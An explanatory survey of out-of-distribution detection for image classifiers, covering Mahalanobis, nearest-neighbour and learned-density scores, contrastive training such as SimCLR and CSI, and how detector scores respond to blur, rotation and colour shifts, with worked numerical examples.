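The subtraction cancels variation unrelated to class. If all the class means coincide along one of the covariance matrix's principal directions, the variance within classes equals the variance of the whole training set along that direction. Moving an input along it then changes both distances by the same amount, so the relative score stays the same.

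This helps when the irrelevant variation would hide a difference in class, but it can make colour rotation harder to detect. If a rotation moves latent points along a direction unrelated to class, the ordinary distance grows but the relative distance does not. Using the relative distance can therefore improve the detection of new classes while making the detector less sensitive to covariate shift.

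The reported benefit of the relative Mahalanobis distance depends on the network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) found the largest gains in networks that had never been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes. Across 12 networks trained on those classes, the ordinary and relative distances both had an average FPR95 of 37.2%. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the relative distance averaged 41.8%, barely better than the ordinary distance. With normalised features, the relative distance averaged 38.9%.

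Kim and Yoon add a different term to Mahalanobis++. An ID image is usually close to only one class mean, so its distances to the class means vary widely. Their MahaVar score subtracts a small multiple of the variance of these distances from the smallest distance. The variance alone is a poor detector, with an average AUROC of 0.599 on ImageNet, but including it raised the Mahalanobis++ average from 0.878 to 0.886. The gain was smallest for ViT-B, whose 768 dimensions are too few for a thousand class means to be equally far apart.

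### How the feature spectrum affects the score

A covariance matrix has a set of principal directions, each with its own variance. The list of these variances from largest to smallest is the feature spectrum. Janiak and colleagues used it to investigate why the same detector works well on one encoder and badly on another. They wrote the squared Mahalanobis distance as a product:

D² = ‖z − μ‖² × (p₁/v₁ + p₂/v₂ + … + p_d/v_d)

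Here v₁ is the variance along the first direction, and p₁ is the share of the point's squared distance from the mean that lies along that direction. The first factor depends only on the distance, and the second only on how the squared distance is divided among the directions.

With variances of 4 and 0.04 along two axes, points one unit from the mean can have squared Mahalanobis distances anywhere from 0.25 to 25. When the spectrum is steep, meaning the variances fall quickly, ID images that are equally far from their class means in Euclidean distance can therefore get very different scores. This spread makes it harder to set a threshold that accepts ID images and also catches OOD images.

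Janiak and colleagues found that, across pretrained networks, detection was better when the product of the within-class spectrum's steepness and the local intrinsic dimension was low. The local intrinsic dimension estimates in how many directions the training points spread out around a given point. They computed both quantities from ID data alone.

When the scores were recalculated using only some of the principal directions, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k performed best with mainly the low-variance directions, while other networks needed most of the full set. Keeping only the high-variance directions to save computation could therefore remove the ones that matter most for detection.

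To change the geometry without retraining, Janiak and colleagues divided each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Choosing β separately for each of the 12 networks, using only ID data, gave an average FPR95 of 35.3%, compared with 37.2% for β = 0 and 36.0% for β = 1. Their rule selects the β at which the product of steepness and dimension is highest for some networks and lowest for others. So although a lower product was better across networks, that pattern can't be used to decide whether to raise or lower the product for a particular network.

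### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's latent point to its k-th nearest training point, usually after normalising the features. Call this distance r. A ball of radius r around the point contains k of the N training points, which gives a rough estimate of the density:

p(z) ≈ k / (N · V · r^d)

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A larger r means a lower density, so the detector can use r directly as its score.

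Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a cluster. If the features of red, green and blue 3s form three separate groups, a single Gaussian for the class has its centre in the empty space between them. An image whose features fell at that centre would get the lowest possible Mahalanobis score, but its nearest-neighbour distance would be large. However, plain nearest-neighbour distance weights all directions equally, so it loses the sensitivity to low-variance directions that Σ⁻¹ provides.

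The table compares the main scores. The two ImageNet columns give the average FPR95 (lower is better) over the same five OOD collections. Müller and Hein used 44 networks, many of them pretrained on larger collections, and Kim and Yoon used three. The CIFAR columns give the average AUROC for a ResNet-18. The last row is a simple baseline that flags images whose most probable class has a low probability.

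| Score | ImageNet, 44 networks (Müller and Hein) | ImageNet, 3 networks (Kim and Yoon) | CIFAR-10 (Kim and Yoon) | CIFAR-100 (Kim and Yoon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.9% | 0.881 | 0.669 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | – | – | – |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 47.4% | 0.908 | 0.828 |
| MahaVar | – | 44.7% | 0.911 | 0.838 |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 63.1% | 0.918 | 0.784 |
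| Highest class probability | 52.7% | 66.4% | 0.899 | 0.787 |

Nearest neighbours did best on CIFAR-10, and Mahalanobis++ was clearly better on ImageNet. Without length normalisation, the Mahalanobis detector did worse than the simple baseline on both CIFAR datasets. Even the best detector on ImageNet accepted about a third of the OOD images on average.

### Learned densities

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network trained to map feature vectors to points that follow a standard Gaussian. To find the density of a feature vector, the detector maps it through the flow, takes the Gaussian density of the result, and corrects for how much the flow stretched or compressed the space at that point. Because the mapping can be nonlinear, a flow can fit curved or uneven clusters that a Gaussian can't.

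In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) fitted flows to the normalised features of image classifiers. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the flow worked best on images that looked least like ImageNet's. Its AUROC was 0.982 on photographs of textures, compared with 0.904 for the best rival method tested. The same rival did better on photographs of nature (0.964 to the flow's 0.818) and places (0.919 to 0.725).

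The flows also detected OOD inputs better after very little training. In one experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.961 after the first pass through the training data to 0.844 after about a thousand passes. As the flow fitted the ID features more closely, it gave higher densities to the OOD features too. This began well before the likelihood of held-out ID data started to fall, which is the usual sign of overfitting, so an engineer couldn't use that sign to decide when to stop training.

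Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, offer another way to learn a density. Following the denoising process as a differential equation gives an estimate of the likelihood. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a ViT-B, with ImageNet as the ID data, and tested it on four OOD collections. A version that used class labels had a lower average FPR95 than the Mahalanobis detector (17.1% against 19.5%), and a version without labels had a lower one than nearest neighbours (22.8% against 39.2%). On features from a convolutional network, ResNet-50d, the Mahalanobis detector did better than the diffusion model with class labels, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.841.

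A more flexible density model doesn't always make a better detector. Järve and colleagues tested the likelihood from a diffusion model with a ResNet-18. When CIFAR-10 was the ID data, the AUROC was 0.917 on the more distant OOD collections, close to the 0.930 of nearest neighbours. When they used 200 ImageNet classes, it fell to 0.638 on distant collections and 0.522, almost chance, on similar ones, while a Gaussian with a separate variance for each feature scored 0.772 and 0.709. They suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes.

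The evidence conflicts on whether fitting the ID features more closely improves OOD detection. Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion models and found that models that assigned higher likelihoods to held-out ID features also detected OOD images better. Cook and colleagues found the reverse as their flows trained for longer. The two experiments used different encoders and different kinds of density model, so neither shows how long to train a new density model.

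Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, offer a way to choose between detectors without OOD data. They measured how tightly a classifier's training clusters had collapsed and used this to predict which scores would be competitive. Predictors fitted to one type of convolutional network also worked on another. Choosing from the predicted shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80% compared with always using the best single score. This figure assumes the user picks the best score on each shortlist, so a user who doesn't know which one is best might gain less.

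### The shell around the centre

In a latent space with many dimensions, almost no familiar images lie near the centre of their cluster. The Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction to have a variance of 1. For a Gaussian cluster, a point's squared distance from the centre is then the sum of d squared values, one for each dimension. Each squared value averages 1, so the sum averages d, and its standard deviation is √(2d). The sum follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom.

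For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the squared distance from the centre averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. About 95% of points lie between 8.6 and 11.4 units from the centre, in a thin shell with a radius of about 10. The density is highest at the centre, about e⁵⁰ times as high as in the shell, but there is very little volume near the centre. A ball of radius 5 has 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume of a ball of radius 10. Moving outward from the centre, the volume increases faster than the density falls, up to a distance of about 10.

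A distance of 10 is therefore ordinary for an ID image in this cluster, and an image counts as "far from the centre" only if it lies beyond the shell. A point at the exact centre would be very unusual, but the Mahalanobis detector gives it the most in-distribution score possible, so it can't flag an alteration that pulls features inwards.

Bomatter and colleagues applied a typicality test to pixel likelihoods, flagging images whose likelihood was much higher or much lower than the training average. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.105 to 0.790, but for celebrity photographs it fell from 0.496 to 0.421. Researchers still disagree about whether shell geometry explains why pixel likelihoods fail, and some attribute the failure to errors in the fitted models instead.

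### A worked example in 100 dimensions

The shell lets us calculate how often an idealised detector would flag a colour-rotated image. Suppose the ID features form a single Gaussian cluster in 100 dimensions and the detector uses its exact mean and covariance. The squared Mahalanobis distances of ID images then follow a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, so a threshold of 124.3 falsely flags 5% of them.

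A rotation moves each point by some displacement δ, measured in the rescaled space. If the direction of δ is unrelated to the point's position, the new squared distance follows a noncentral chi-square distribution. Its average is 100 + λ, where the noncentrality λ is the squared length of δ. To connect λ with the angle, assume that latent movement is proportional to pixel movement, which varies as sin(θ/2), and that it reaches 10 units at 180°. Then

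λ = 100 · sin²(θ/2)

and the detection rates are:

| Rotation | Latent displacement | λ | Average squared distance | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5% |
| 30° | 2.6 | 6.7 | 106.7 | 12% |
| 60° | 5.0 | 25 | 125 | 50% |
| 90° | 7.1 | 50 | 150 | 91% |
| 180° | 10.0 | 100 | 200 | over 99.9% |

At 30°, the average score rises by 6.7, less than half the standard deviation of the ID scores, so the detector misses most of the rotated images. At 60°, the average score is almost exactly at the threshold. At 180°, a typical point has moved 10 units, but its displacement is nearly perpendicular to its original position, so it is about 14 units from the centre instead of the 20 it would reach by moving directly outward.

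These rates depend heavily on the maximum displacement of 10 units, which is assumed, not measured. With a maximum of 5 units, λ would be 25 at 180° and the detector would flag only half the images. The example also leaves out hue loops whose displacement peaks before 180° and rotated images that approach another class's cluster.

The same shift is harder to detect in more dimensions. If the cluster had 768 dimensions, as in ViT-B, and the rotation moved the points no farther than before, the threshold would be about 834. The detector would flag 35% of images at 90° instead of 91%, and 78% at 180°. The additional dimensions add random variation that raises the standard deviation of the ID squared distances from about 14 to 39, while the rotation still adds only 50 or 100 to the squared distance. A detector restricted to the directions that the rotation affects would avoid this loss, but its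 designer would have to know those directions in advance.

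## How training cancels or enlarges the movement

The same augmentation, such as a colour rotation, can move a photograph's latent point far in one encoder and hardly at all in another. Much of this difference comes from training, which can reward an encoder for producing similar outputs when an image is altered or for producing different ones.

### Pulling altered copies together

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels by comparing images with one another. In SimCLR, a widely used version, the software makes two randomly altered copies of every photograph in a batch. The loss falls when the two copies of one photograph get more similar features, and also when copies of different photographs get less similar ones. For a copy with feature vector z and a partner z⁺ from the same photograph, the loss is

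L = −log [ exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / (exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(z, z⁻)/τ)) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the copies z⁻ of all other photographs, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Take τ = 0.5 and a tiny batch with only two copies of another photograph, both at a similarity of 0. If the partner's similarity is 0.5, the loss is 0.55. Pulling the partner in to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.29. Leaving the partner at 0.5 and pushing the other two copies out to −0.5 lowers it to 0.24.

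The random alterations usually include colour changes. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) used a standard combination of crops, horizontal flips, colour jitter and greyscale. The jitter added noise to hue, saturation and brightness 80% of the time, and the greyscale step removed all colour 20% of the time. When one copy of a red car turns orange and the other purple, the encoder lowers its loss by giving them the same features, so a hue change moves the input less. This holds only over the trained range, because training with jitter of up to 30° doesn't directly reward the encoder for keeping features the same under a 150° rotation.

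Adding colour jitter to an ordinary classifier's training images can even out accuracy across hues, but it constrains the features less than a contrastive loss does. The classifier only has to give differently coloured copies of an image the same label. With 768 features and ten classes, the class scores depend on at most ten directions in the latent space, so a point can move along the other 758 without changing them. The contrastive loss compares whole feature vectors, but in SimCLR these come from a projection head, a small network after the encoder. The encoder's output can keep colour information that the projection head removes, so a detector's response to colour rotation may depend on which output it uses.

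The part of the contrastive loss that pushes different photographs apart preserves information that classification doesn't need. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classes of points that differ in one coordinate, x₁. A network trained only to tell the classes apart could discard the other coordinate, x₂, and a density score on its features detected OOD points with an AUROC of 0.67. Adding the contrastive loss made the features depend on x₂ as well, and the AUROC rose to 1.00. On photographs, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, adding the contrastive loss raised the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.909.

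### Pushing altered copies apart

Experiments with SimCLR had shown that some alterations, such as turning the picture on its side, could make the features worse for classification when the loss pulled the copies together. Tack and colleagues instead trained the encoder to treat the results of these alterations as different images. They introduced the term "distribution-shifting transformations" for such alterations and called their method CSI, for "contrasting shifted instances". The rotation in their main experiments turns the picture by 90°, 180° or 270° and leaves its hues unchanged.

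Training works as follows:

1. The software makes four versions of each photograph, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.
2. The SimCLR loss treats the four versions as four separate photographs. Two jittered copies of an upright horse attract each other, as do two jittered copies of the sideways horse, but the upright and sideways copies repel each other.
3. A small classifier learns to predict the angle from the encoder's features, and its loss counts equally with the contrastive one.

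The same training run therefore shrinks the displacement caused by colour jitter and enlarges the one caused by rotation. The horse's point should barely move when its colours change within the jitter's range, but should move a long way when the picture is turned on its side.

The image of the sideways horse substitutes for real outliers, which the designer doesn't have. Tack and colleagues also tried using real images from outside the training set as negatives, and detection got worse. They attribute this to the loss also pushing those outside images away from one another, so the encoder has to learn to separate them, which detection doesn't require.

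The basic CSI score multiplies two quantities:

s(x) = max over m of cos(z(x), z(x_m)) · ‖z(x)‖

The score multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training image x_m by the length, or norm, of the feature vector. A higher score means a more familiar image, which reverses the convention used so far. An image with a similarity of 0.9 and a norm of 10 scores 9. Another with the same similarity but a norm of 6 scores 5.4, so a detector can flag it even though its features point in an equally familiar direction.

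The norm helps separate ID from OOD images because contrastive training tends to give ID images longer feature vectors. This is odd, since the loss normalises the vectors before comparing them. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way to reduce the effect of a given difference between two copies of an image. When they trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, similarity alone gave an average AUROC of 0.901, norm alone 0.927 and their product 0.933. Müller and Hein improved the Mahalanobis detector by discarding feature length, so whether length helps depends on how the network was trained and on the score.

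The full CSI score repeats this calculation for all four rotations of the test image, comparing each with training images rotated by the same angle. It then adds the angle classifier's output for the correct angle and averages over random crops and other mild alterations. A high CSI result therefore reflects several signals, including latent distance.

### Measuring OOD-ness

Tack and colleagues proposed choosing a distribution-shifting augmentation by measuring the "OOD-ness" of each candidate. They train an ordinary SimCLR encoder, score the original and altered images with the formula above, and compute the AUROC between the two groups.

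They tested six alterations on one-class CIFAR-10. In this benchmark, the encoder trains on a single class, such as horses, and the detector has to flag the other nine. The results are averages over the ten choices of training class. Ordinary SimCLR, with none of the six alterations, had an AUROC of 0.879. Each alteration was then added to training in one of two ways, as another change to ignore or as a source of different images:

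| Alteration | OOD-ness | Detection AUROC, treated as the same image | Detection AUROC, treated as a different image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image rotation | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.943 |
| Shuffled image tiles | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Cutout (a blanked-out patch) | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.885 |
| Blur | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Noise | 0.744 | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Sobel filtering (edges only) | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.883 |

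Training the encoder to ignore image rotation lowered detection performance by 0.114, while training it to separate rotated images from the originals raised it by 0.064. The two alterations with the highest OOD-ness also gave the largest gains when the encoder learned to separate them. OOD-ness is a less reliable guide to the benefit in the middle of the ranking, where Cutout had the third-highest OOD-ness but the second-smallest gain.

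Repulsion between rotated copies accounts for only part of rotation's gain. The AUROC was 0.916 without the angle classifier, and 0.886 with the angle classifier but no contrastive loss. Better detection also doesn't imply better features for other purposes. A simple classifier on top of the encoder identified CIFAR-10's classes about equally well with CSI (90.2%) and with SimCLR (90.5%).

The OOD-ness of an alteration depends on the encoder. The SimCLR encoder had learned to ignore colour jitter but not image rotation, so a hue rotation within the jitter's range would probably have an OOD-ness near 0.5, which is chance. The same hue rotation might have a high OOD-ness with an encoder trained without jitter. Tack and colleagues didn't measure hue rotation, and its OOD-ness can't be inferred from their figure of 0.852 for turning an image on its side.

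### Why ignoring colour can improve detection

Training a model to ignore colour can also make it a better detector. When Tack and colleagues removed colour jitter from the augmentations SimCLR is trained to ignore, the model's AUROC on the same benchmark fell from 0.879 to 0.788. Removing the greyscale step lowered it to 0.784.

This is probably because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without jitter the encoder can match them by colour and learn little about shape. Colour invariance also helps directly on this benchmark, because the outliers are other classes. An encoder that separates red cars from blue ones spreads the ID points over a larger region, where a truck is more likely to land near a car.

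Counting greyscale copies as different images gave an AUROC of 0.883, slightly above the 0.879 from treating them as the same image and far above the 0.784 from leaving them out. With image rotation, by contrast, treating the copies as the same image was worse than leaving them out. Of these experiments, removing colour is the closest to colour rotation, but Tack and colleagues report no test in which hue-shifted copies counted as different images.

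These AUROCs measure only the detection of new classes. An encoder trained to ignore hue should be bad at flagging a recoloured photograph of a familiar class. A designer who wants warnings about both trucks and oddly coloured cars may therefore need two encoders, or a separate check on colour.

### Alterations already present in the training data

Pushing rotated copies apart relies on rotation making an image unfamiliar, which it doesn't do for every training set. A close-up of woven fabric looks much the same on its side. When Tack and colleagues trained encoders on a collection of textures and used images of textiles as outliers, CSI with image rotation did worse than ordinary SimCLR, while CSI with added noise did better.

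Even within an ordinary photograph collection, rotation shifts some images and leaves others looking familiar. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rotation Has Two Sides*, labelled CIFAR-10's training photographs by hand and found that 9.1% had no definite upright orientation. The share was 18.5% for cats, 17.0% for birds and 15.3% for planes, but only 0.9% for cars. A typical case is a plane photographed from below against the sky. CSI pushes the four rotations of this picture apart and trains its classifier to predict their angles, which nobody could identify from the image.

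CSI was also worse at recognising these images as ID. For planes, its AUROC was 0.932 on test photographs with a definite orientation and 0.731 on those without one. For cats, it was 0.908 and 0.794.

Wang and colleagues used the latent space to find the exceptions. They first trained a contrastive encoder without rotation and recorded the features of the original photographs. They then trained a selector to choose one image from each group of four, which contained one image at each angle, so that the chosen images had the same overall distribution of features as the originals. The groups mixed different photographs, because otherwise the selector could always have picked the unrotated one. After training, they counted a rotated copy as in-distribution if the selector rated it at least as highly as its original.

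They then changed CSI's training so that it pulled these copies towards their originals and skipped the angle prediction for them. The AUROC on planes without a definite orientation rose from 0.731 to 0.842. Over all images and classes it rose only from 0.943 to 0.948, as expected, because most photographs have a right way up.

The method also worked for other alterations. On photographs of house numbers, the selector rated nearly half of the zeros as upside down, because a flipped zero still looks like a zero. In principle, it could also pick out hue-rotated cars that look like ordinary training images, although Wang and colleagues did not try this. Some hue-rotated cars would look that way, and pushing them away from the training clusters would train the encoder to treat familiar inputs as outliers.

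### Compact clusters without shifted examples

In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)* (2023), Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues argued that a detector can do nearly as well without any such assumption about the data. In their view, what matters is that the ID points form a compact cluster, and ordinary contrastive learning hinders this by pushing every photograph away from every other.

Researchers trained SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for thousands of passes through the data, much longer than usual. Detection peaked within a few hundred passes and then got considerably worse. The features had not become less informative, since they remained almost as useful for classification. But the in-distribution points had spread more and more evenly over a sphere, which made an outlier more likely to have one close by.

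To remedy this, they scaled the encoder's output to length 1 before it entered the projection head. Changing the vector's length then couldn't reduce the loss, so the encoder had to adjust the vector's direction. This kept the cluster denser and greatly slowed the decline. They also used SimSiam, a method that pulls copies of one photograph together without pushing different photographs apart, and further adjusted how it learns.

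On one-class CIFAR-10, the modified SimSiam had an AUROC of 0.925 when it combined scores from several layers of the network, compared with 0.943 for CSI. It needed one pass through the network per test image, whereas CSI needed 160. The order reversed when outliers made up 10% of the training data, with 0.885 for SimSiam and 0.845 for CSI. Such contamination is realistic because few people check every image in a large collection. A compact cluster leaves less room around the outliers in the training data for other outliers to be mistaken for familiar images.

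The same experiments show that shifted examples can still add something. The table gives results without combining layers, for encoders with the normalised output:

| Training method | Clean training data | 10% outliers in training data |
|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 0.917 | 0.863 |
| SimCLR | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| SimCLR with rotated copies pushed apart | 0.929 | 0.839 |

Pushing rotated copies apart improved SimCLR in both conditions, and the resulting detector was the best of the three on clean data. Compactness recovers much of the benefit of shifted examples, but not all of it on a benchmark where rotation suits most of the images. With compactness, the designer doesn't have to guess which alterations make an image unfamiliar, but still has to choose which ones the encoder should ignore, because SimSiam also learns by pulling altered copies together.

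### Training recipes for ordinary classifiers

Many engineers don't train an encoder for detection. They download a classifier and attach a score to it, which makes the detector dependent on a training recipe that someone else chose to maximise accuracy. In 2025, Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared two versions of ResNet-50 from torchvision, a popular software library. The newer recipe made the classifier more accurate but made one common detection score much worse. That score uses the largest class number, before the rescaling into probabilities:

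| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | AUROC, largest class number | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older recipe | 76.2% | 0.830 | 0.806 |
| Newer recipe | 80.9% | 0.728 | 0.799 |
| Newer recipe, last layer retrained | 80.3% | 0.831 | 0.799 |

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained smaller networks with one ingredient of the recipe at a time. Two ingredients that alter the labels caused most of the damage. Label smoothing moves a small share of the target, typically 10%, from the correct class to all classes equally. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels, so a picture might be 70% dog and 30% truck. Both reduce the largest class number by a greater proportion for ID images than for OOD ones. For example, if an ID image's number falls 40%, from 20 to 12, and an OOD image's falls 15%, from 15 to 12.75, the OOD image now looks more familiar.

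The nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, which suggests that most of the damage was in the last layer and that latent distances were preserved. Retraining only that layer, without label smoothing or mixup, returned the other score almost exactly to its earlier level.

Training augmentations that altered only the images, such as blanking out patches or changing brightness, had little effect in these tests. But the OOD images came from new classes, so the results don't show whether colour augmentation weakens the response to colour rotation.

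Label smoothing can even help a density score. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, Winkens and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC of a Gaussian density score from 0.639 to 0.741. Contrastive training alone gave 0.721, and the two together gave 0.783. They suggest that label smoothing makes each class's cluster tighter, so a Gaussian fits it better. The two studies used different networks and images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the score, but their results are compatible. Label smoothing can spoil the class numbers while leaving the features usable, or even improving them for a score that relies on tight clusters.

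Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested this dependence on a larger scale by applying 21 detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Among networks no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, so higher accuracy brought no general improvement in detection and perhaps a slight decline.

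The type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of training recipe and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone. Several detectors performed best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, on which researchers usually develop them. Scores based on distances or feature statistics generally varied less across recipes, and Krumpl and colleagues recommend them for networks with heavily modified training. Their main study covers a single architecture, though a preliminary check on vision transformers gave similar results.

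The highest class probability distinguished ID images from OOD images with an average AUROC of 0.907 when the networks had labelled the ID images correctly, but only 0.677 when they had mislabelled them. For nearest-neighbour distance, the average fell only from 0.891 to 0.840. A detector that uses latent distance is therefore much less likely than one that uses class probability to flag a mislabelled ID image as OOD.

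## What happens to distance when the strength or colour of a shift is varied

Detection benchmarks usually pair one collection of images with another, such as CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers. There is no agreed measure of how much two collections differ, so these tests can't show whether latent distance grows steadily as images become less familiar. In *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) noted that with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, most detectors did better on OOD collections classed as "near" than on those classed as "far", the opposite of what those labels suggest. They proposed altering the ID images in steps of known strength and tracking how the detector's score changes.

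### Noise, blur, brightness and rotation in steps

Xu-Darme and colleagues altered test images by adding noise, blurring, darkening and rotating them. At each strength of each alteration, they averaged a detector's confidence over the altered images. Confidence is the reverse of a suspicion score, so a distance-based detector's confidence falls as latent distance grows. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between strength and average confidence, which is −1 if confidence falls at every step and +1 if it rises at every step. This correlation uses only the order of the values, so it can be used to compare detectors whose scores have different scales.

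For brightness, they blended each image with black and recorded the share of the original that remained, so confidence should rise with that share. They split the rotations at 180°, because an image turned further than that is on its way back to upright. The table gives the correlations for two of the detectors they tested:

| Alteration | Expected sign | Mahalanobis: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Nearest neighbour: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
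|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | − | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.36 | −0.02 | −0.99 |
| Blur | − | +0.41 | +0.68 | +0.98 | −0.88 | −0.79 | −1.00 |
| Brightness | + | +0.84 | +0.84 | −0.35 | +0.99 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Image rotation, 0° to 180° | − | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.46 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Image rotation, 180° to 360° | + | +0.19 | +0.20 | +0.11 | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.50 |

The Mahalanobis detector tracked noise perfectly, but on all three collections its confidence tended to rise rather than fall as the images became blurrier. On ImageNet it also tended to rise as the images got darker. The nearest-neighbour detector's confidence tended to fall as each shift grew stronger, as expected, although on CIFAR-100 it hardly tracked noise.

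A rank correlation doesn't show how much the confidence changed. Average confidences of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 give a correlation of −1, and so do 10, 6 and 2, though only the larger fall would probably push many images below a threshold.

A correlation doesn't measure the size of a change, which matters most for blur. Xu-Darme and colleagues blurred images by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of a 3 × 3 block. They varied the strength by changing the standard deviation of the Gaussian that sets the weights, up to 10 pixels. In such a small block, the weights are almost equal once the standard deviation reaches 3, when the middle pixel's weight along each axis is 0.346, compared with 0.334 at 10. Most of the nominal range therefore changes the picture very little, and even the strongest setting is a mild blur for an ImageNet photograph. Confidence rose consistently with blur strength,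 with a correlation of +0.98, but the rise may have been small.

When images were rotated, every detector's average confidence peaked at regular intervals, every 45° for CIFAR-10 and every 90° for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that the networks may be partly invariant to rotations of those sizes. The pixel grid could also contribute to the peaks at 90°, though not those at 45°, because a quarter turn maps a square grid exactly onto itself, with no interpolation and no empty corners to fill.

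Colour rotation, which the benchmark didn't include, would raise the same difficulty because the loop an image traces in latent space as its hue rotates can turn back before 180°. A low rank correlation between angle and distance could then mean either that the score doesn't change with hue or that it changes a lot but both rises and falls. Plotting the average distance at each angle would distinguish the two cases.

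### How blurring can bring a point closer

Early layers of an image network respond largely to contrast between neighbouring pixels, and blurring reduces that contrast. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the next outputs 200 − 50 = 150 at the edge. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours changes the middle of the row to 50, 100, 150, 200, and the filter's largest output drops to 50. If the outputs of many filters shrink in this way, the features of different photographs become more alike. Extreme blurring turns every photograph into a plain patch of colour.

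A simple model connects this to distance. Suppose an alteration moves every latent point a fraction t of the way towards a common point u. Let S be the average squared distance of a class's points from the class mean before the alteration, and let U be the squared distance from that mean to u. The average squared distance afterwards is

(1 − t)²S + t²U

If u lies close to the class mean, the distance simply shrinks. But it also shrinks at first when u is far away. With S = 100 and U = 400, the common point is twice as far from the mean as a typical image is, and the distances run as follows:

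| Fraction of the way to u | Average squared distance from the class mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 205 |
| 1 | 400 |

A mild alteration therefore lowers the score and a strong one raises it. When t is small, the points' scatter around the class mean shrinks in proportion to t, while the drift of the whole group adds a term that grows with t². This shrinkage is the negative cross term in the displacement identity. Noise adds contrast between neighbouring pixels instead of removing it, so there is less reason to expect it to shrink the scatter.

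This explanation of the Mahalanobis results is conjecture. Xu-Darme and colleagues mention weakened activations only to explain a different detector, which counts how many of a network's units fall outside the range recorded in training. Blurring and darkening keep more units within that range, which can raise that detector's confidence. Testing the same idea for the Mahalanobis distance would require measuring how the features move relative to the class means.

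The nearest-neighbour detector did better with blur, possibly because it usually normalises the length of feature vectors, which cancels any uniform shrinking towards zero. But the two detectors also weight directions differently, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

### Where unfamiliar features gather

The idea of a common point has independent support. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported that the features of OOD images tend to concentrate in one small region of a trained network's latent space. In one demonstration, they trained a small network on handwritten digits and compared the digits' features with those of clothing pictures. The two sets of features lay close together before training. During training, the digits' features moved away, while most of the clothing features stayed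 near the starting point.

Their explanation follows from the way training changes a network's weights. Let F(x) be the features of an image x, and let x₁, x₂, … be the training images. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the features change at the rate

dF(x)/dt = − Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) gₘ

where t is now training time and gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training image xₘ. Θ(x, xₘ) measures how far a change of weights that alters the features of xₘ also alters those of x. If x has little in common with the training images in this sense, Θ is small and the features of x barely move. The equation holds for any image, but it doesn't say which images will have a small Θ. That a given kind of OOD image does is an empirical matter.

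Huang and colleagues built a detector on this pattern. They estimated the common point by averaging the features of random-noise images, then flagged images whose features lay close to it. In a face-recognition network, the images farthest from the point were mostly clear faces. Poor-quality faces lay closer, followed by things that only resemble faces, and images with no face lay closest. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2025) links neural collapse to the observation that ID features usually lie farther from the origin than OOD features. As the training clusters spread out evenly around a centre, images that don't belong to any cluster stay near the centre.

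A point near that centre can still be far from every training cluster. If the class means lie 10 units from the centre and each cluster has a radius of 2, an image at the centre is well outside all of them. Distance-based detection can therefore work even when OOD features concentrate near the centre. This concentration corresponds to a large U in the model above.

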